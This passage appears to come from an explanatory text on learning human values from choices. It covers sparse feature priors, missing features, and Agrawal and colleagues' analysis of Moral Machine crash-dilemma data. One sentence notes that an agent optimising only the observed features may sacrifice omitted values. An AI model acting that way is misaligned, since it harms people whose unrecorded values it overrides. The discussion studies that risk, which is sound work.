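The model needs eight refusals before it favours the right answer. If 50 of the other trips had the feature, the prior odds would be even and one refusal would be enough. If the traveller accepts the second trip once by accident, the odds fall by a factor of 10 and the model needs 11 refusals instead of eight.

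A dataset may not contain eight choices involving the same trip. With 300 random pairs of the 100 trips, each trip appears in only six pairs on average. The power-law version of the IBP allows many more rare features in total, but it makes this inference slightly harder. With a discount of 0.5, the prior odds are 1 to 199, and the model needs nine refusals instead of eight.

If no trip in the data includes a bullfight, no number of choices can reveal the traveller's objection to bullfights. Nor can choices reveal the value of anything that all the options share. People rarely choose between a hotel with breathable air and one without, so their choices don't show how much they value breathing. Missing such values is dangerous because an agent that optimises the remaining features may sacrifice them, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes describes. A researcher can improve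 coverage by offering unusual options, but has to think of them first. The fifth premise is therefore the hardest to defend for any dataset of everyday choices.

### Is a sparse prior fair to human values?

Without a strong prior against rare features, a learner would credit people with many values they do not have. This is a good statistical reason to set the odds at 1 to 99, though one could object that such a prior is biased against people with many different values. If a feature has no effect on the traveller, eight choices in a row will still favour it by chance one time in 256, so a learner that considers 1,000 irrelevant features should expect about four of them to pass the test of eight choices. If it required only two choices, it would expect about 250.

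Sparsity may also be realistic. Austerweil's working hypothesis is that the mind uses the simplest representation that fits what a person sees and already knows. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that relatively few factors drive most everyday preferences, and their results with ten named dimensions fit this assumption. But ten dimensions could predict most choices between films and still leave out a concern that matters in one choice out of a hundred.

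The objection to a sparse prior is that it errs mainly on whatever is rare in the data. If the rows are people instead of trips, the same calculation applies to a value that only one of 99 other people is known to hold. The model needs eight consistent choices before it attributes this value to another person, but only one for a value that half of them hold. More data would eventually correct this, but an agent may have to act before then, and people with unusual values would get an agent suited to the majority.

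Much of the unfairness comes from considering only the most probable answer. After four refusals, the probability that the second trip has the disliked feature is only 12 per cent. But if wrongly booking the trip is at least eight times as bad as wrongly avoiding it, the agent should already avoid it or ask. A sparse prior is a reasonable guess about which features an option has, but it doesn't measure how bad it would be to overlook one, so a designer has to supply that judgement separately.

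### Missing features in the Moral Machine data

Researchers can sometimes find missing features by examining a simple model's errors. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

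Their starting model was a BTL model with a fixed feature basis. Each side's value was the sum of the weights of its characters, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, with penalties if saving that side required the car to swerve or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same information. The BTL model was 75.6 per cent accurate and the network 76.8 per cent, so the BTL model was missing something.

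The obvious next step would be to look at the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differ most from people's choices. With so many dilemmas, however, the largest differences are often noise. If $y$ is the observed choice rate, $f$ the true rate and $g$ the simple model's prediction, then

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the dilemma with the largest difference, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent made that choice. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network, whose predictions are less noisy once it has enough data.

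The simple model differed most from the network when a person was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the person meant swerving. In one such dilemma, 30 per cent of participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27 per cent and the simple model 70 per cent, because the simple model's two penalties together outweighed the difference between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a feature for choosing humans over animals, and similar features for age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of lives. In later rounds, they added narrower distinctions and combinations of up to three features.

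| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six general contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With narrower contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final model matched the network's accuracy, and people can read all its features. The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, but the features behind it include some striking moral distinctions. Here again, a feature's contribution to accuracy is a poor guide to its moral importance.

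Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments with new participants:

- **Criminals.** When the alternative was saving a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other people. All 18 comparisons were significant.
- **Children crossing illegally.** Participants were expected to blame children less if no adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none.
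- **Unclear legality.** When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading towards a man or a large person, participants treated him or her almost like someone crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

Here, the designers of the experiment had already supplied every elementary feature, since 42 numbers describe a dilemma completely. The missing features were combinations of these, as in Choi and Kim's work. The network located the errors, but the researchers had to recognise what the dilemmas had in common and name it. They consider this human step an advantage because it helps keep out spurious features, but it also makes the method depend on what researchers can recognise. The data also cover only crashes involving strangers, so they cannot show how much people value keeping promises or caring for their families.

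### Prediction and endorsement

The feature for criminals predicts choices, and new participants behaved as expected. But the experiments did not test whether people agree that a criminal has less claim to be saved from a car than other people. Some might defend this view, and others might be ashamed of it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the findings about men and large people reflect motivated reasoning, in which participants assume guilt when it suits them. If so, the feature describes a bias, and an agent that treated it as a value would repeat the participants' mistake.

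A second test is to describe the inferred feature to the person and ask whether they endorse it as something they care about. This can expose biases, habits and means to other ends, which prediction cannot distinguish from values. Alice, for example, could explain that she eats vegetables only for her health.

People are not reliable judges of their own values either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say they value, that people overlook their own biases, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. A description can also appeal to people because it is flattering or well written. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the film participants preferred corrected summaries even when the corrections did not improve predictions. They may have recognised something true about themselves that 20 choices could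 not show, or they may have liked a summary they had helped to write.

A better test would ask people about specific consequences as well as descriptions. Alice could say whether she would want ice cream if it were as healthy as vegetables, and a later meal could show whether she was right. A Moral Machine participant could see the rule about criminals next to the decisions it explains, then say whether a car should follow it. If the participant rejects the rule but keeps making the same decisions, a designer has to choose whether the car should follow the participant's decisions or their stated judgment. More data of either kind will not settle the choice, because it depends on a normative assumption about which one expresses the person's values.
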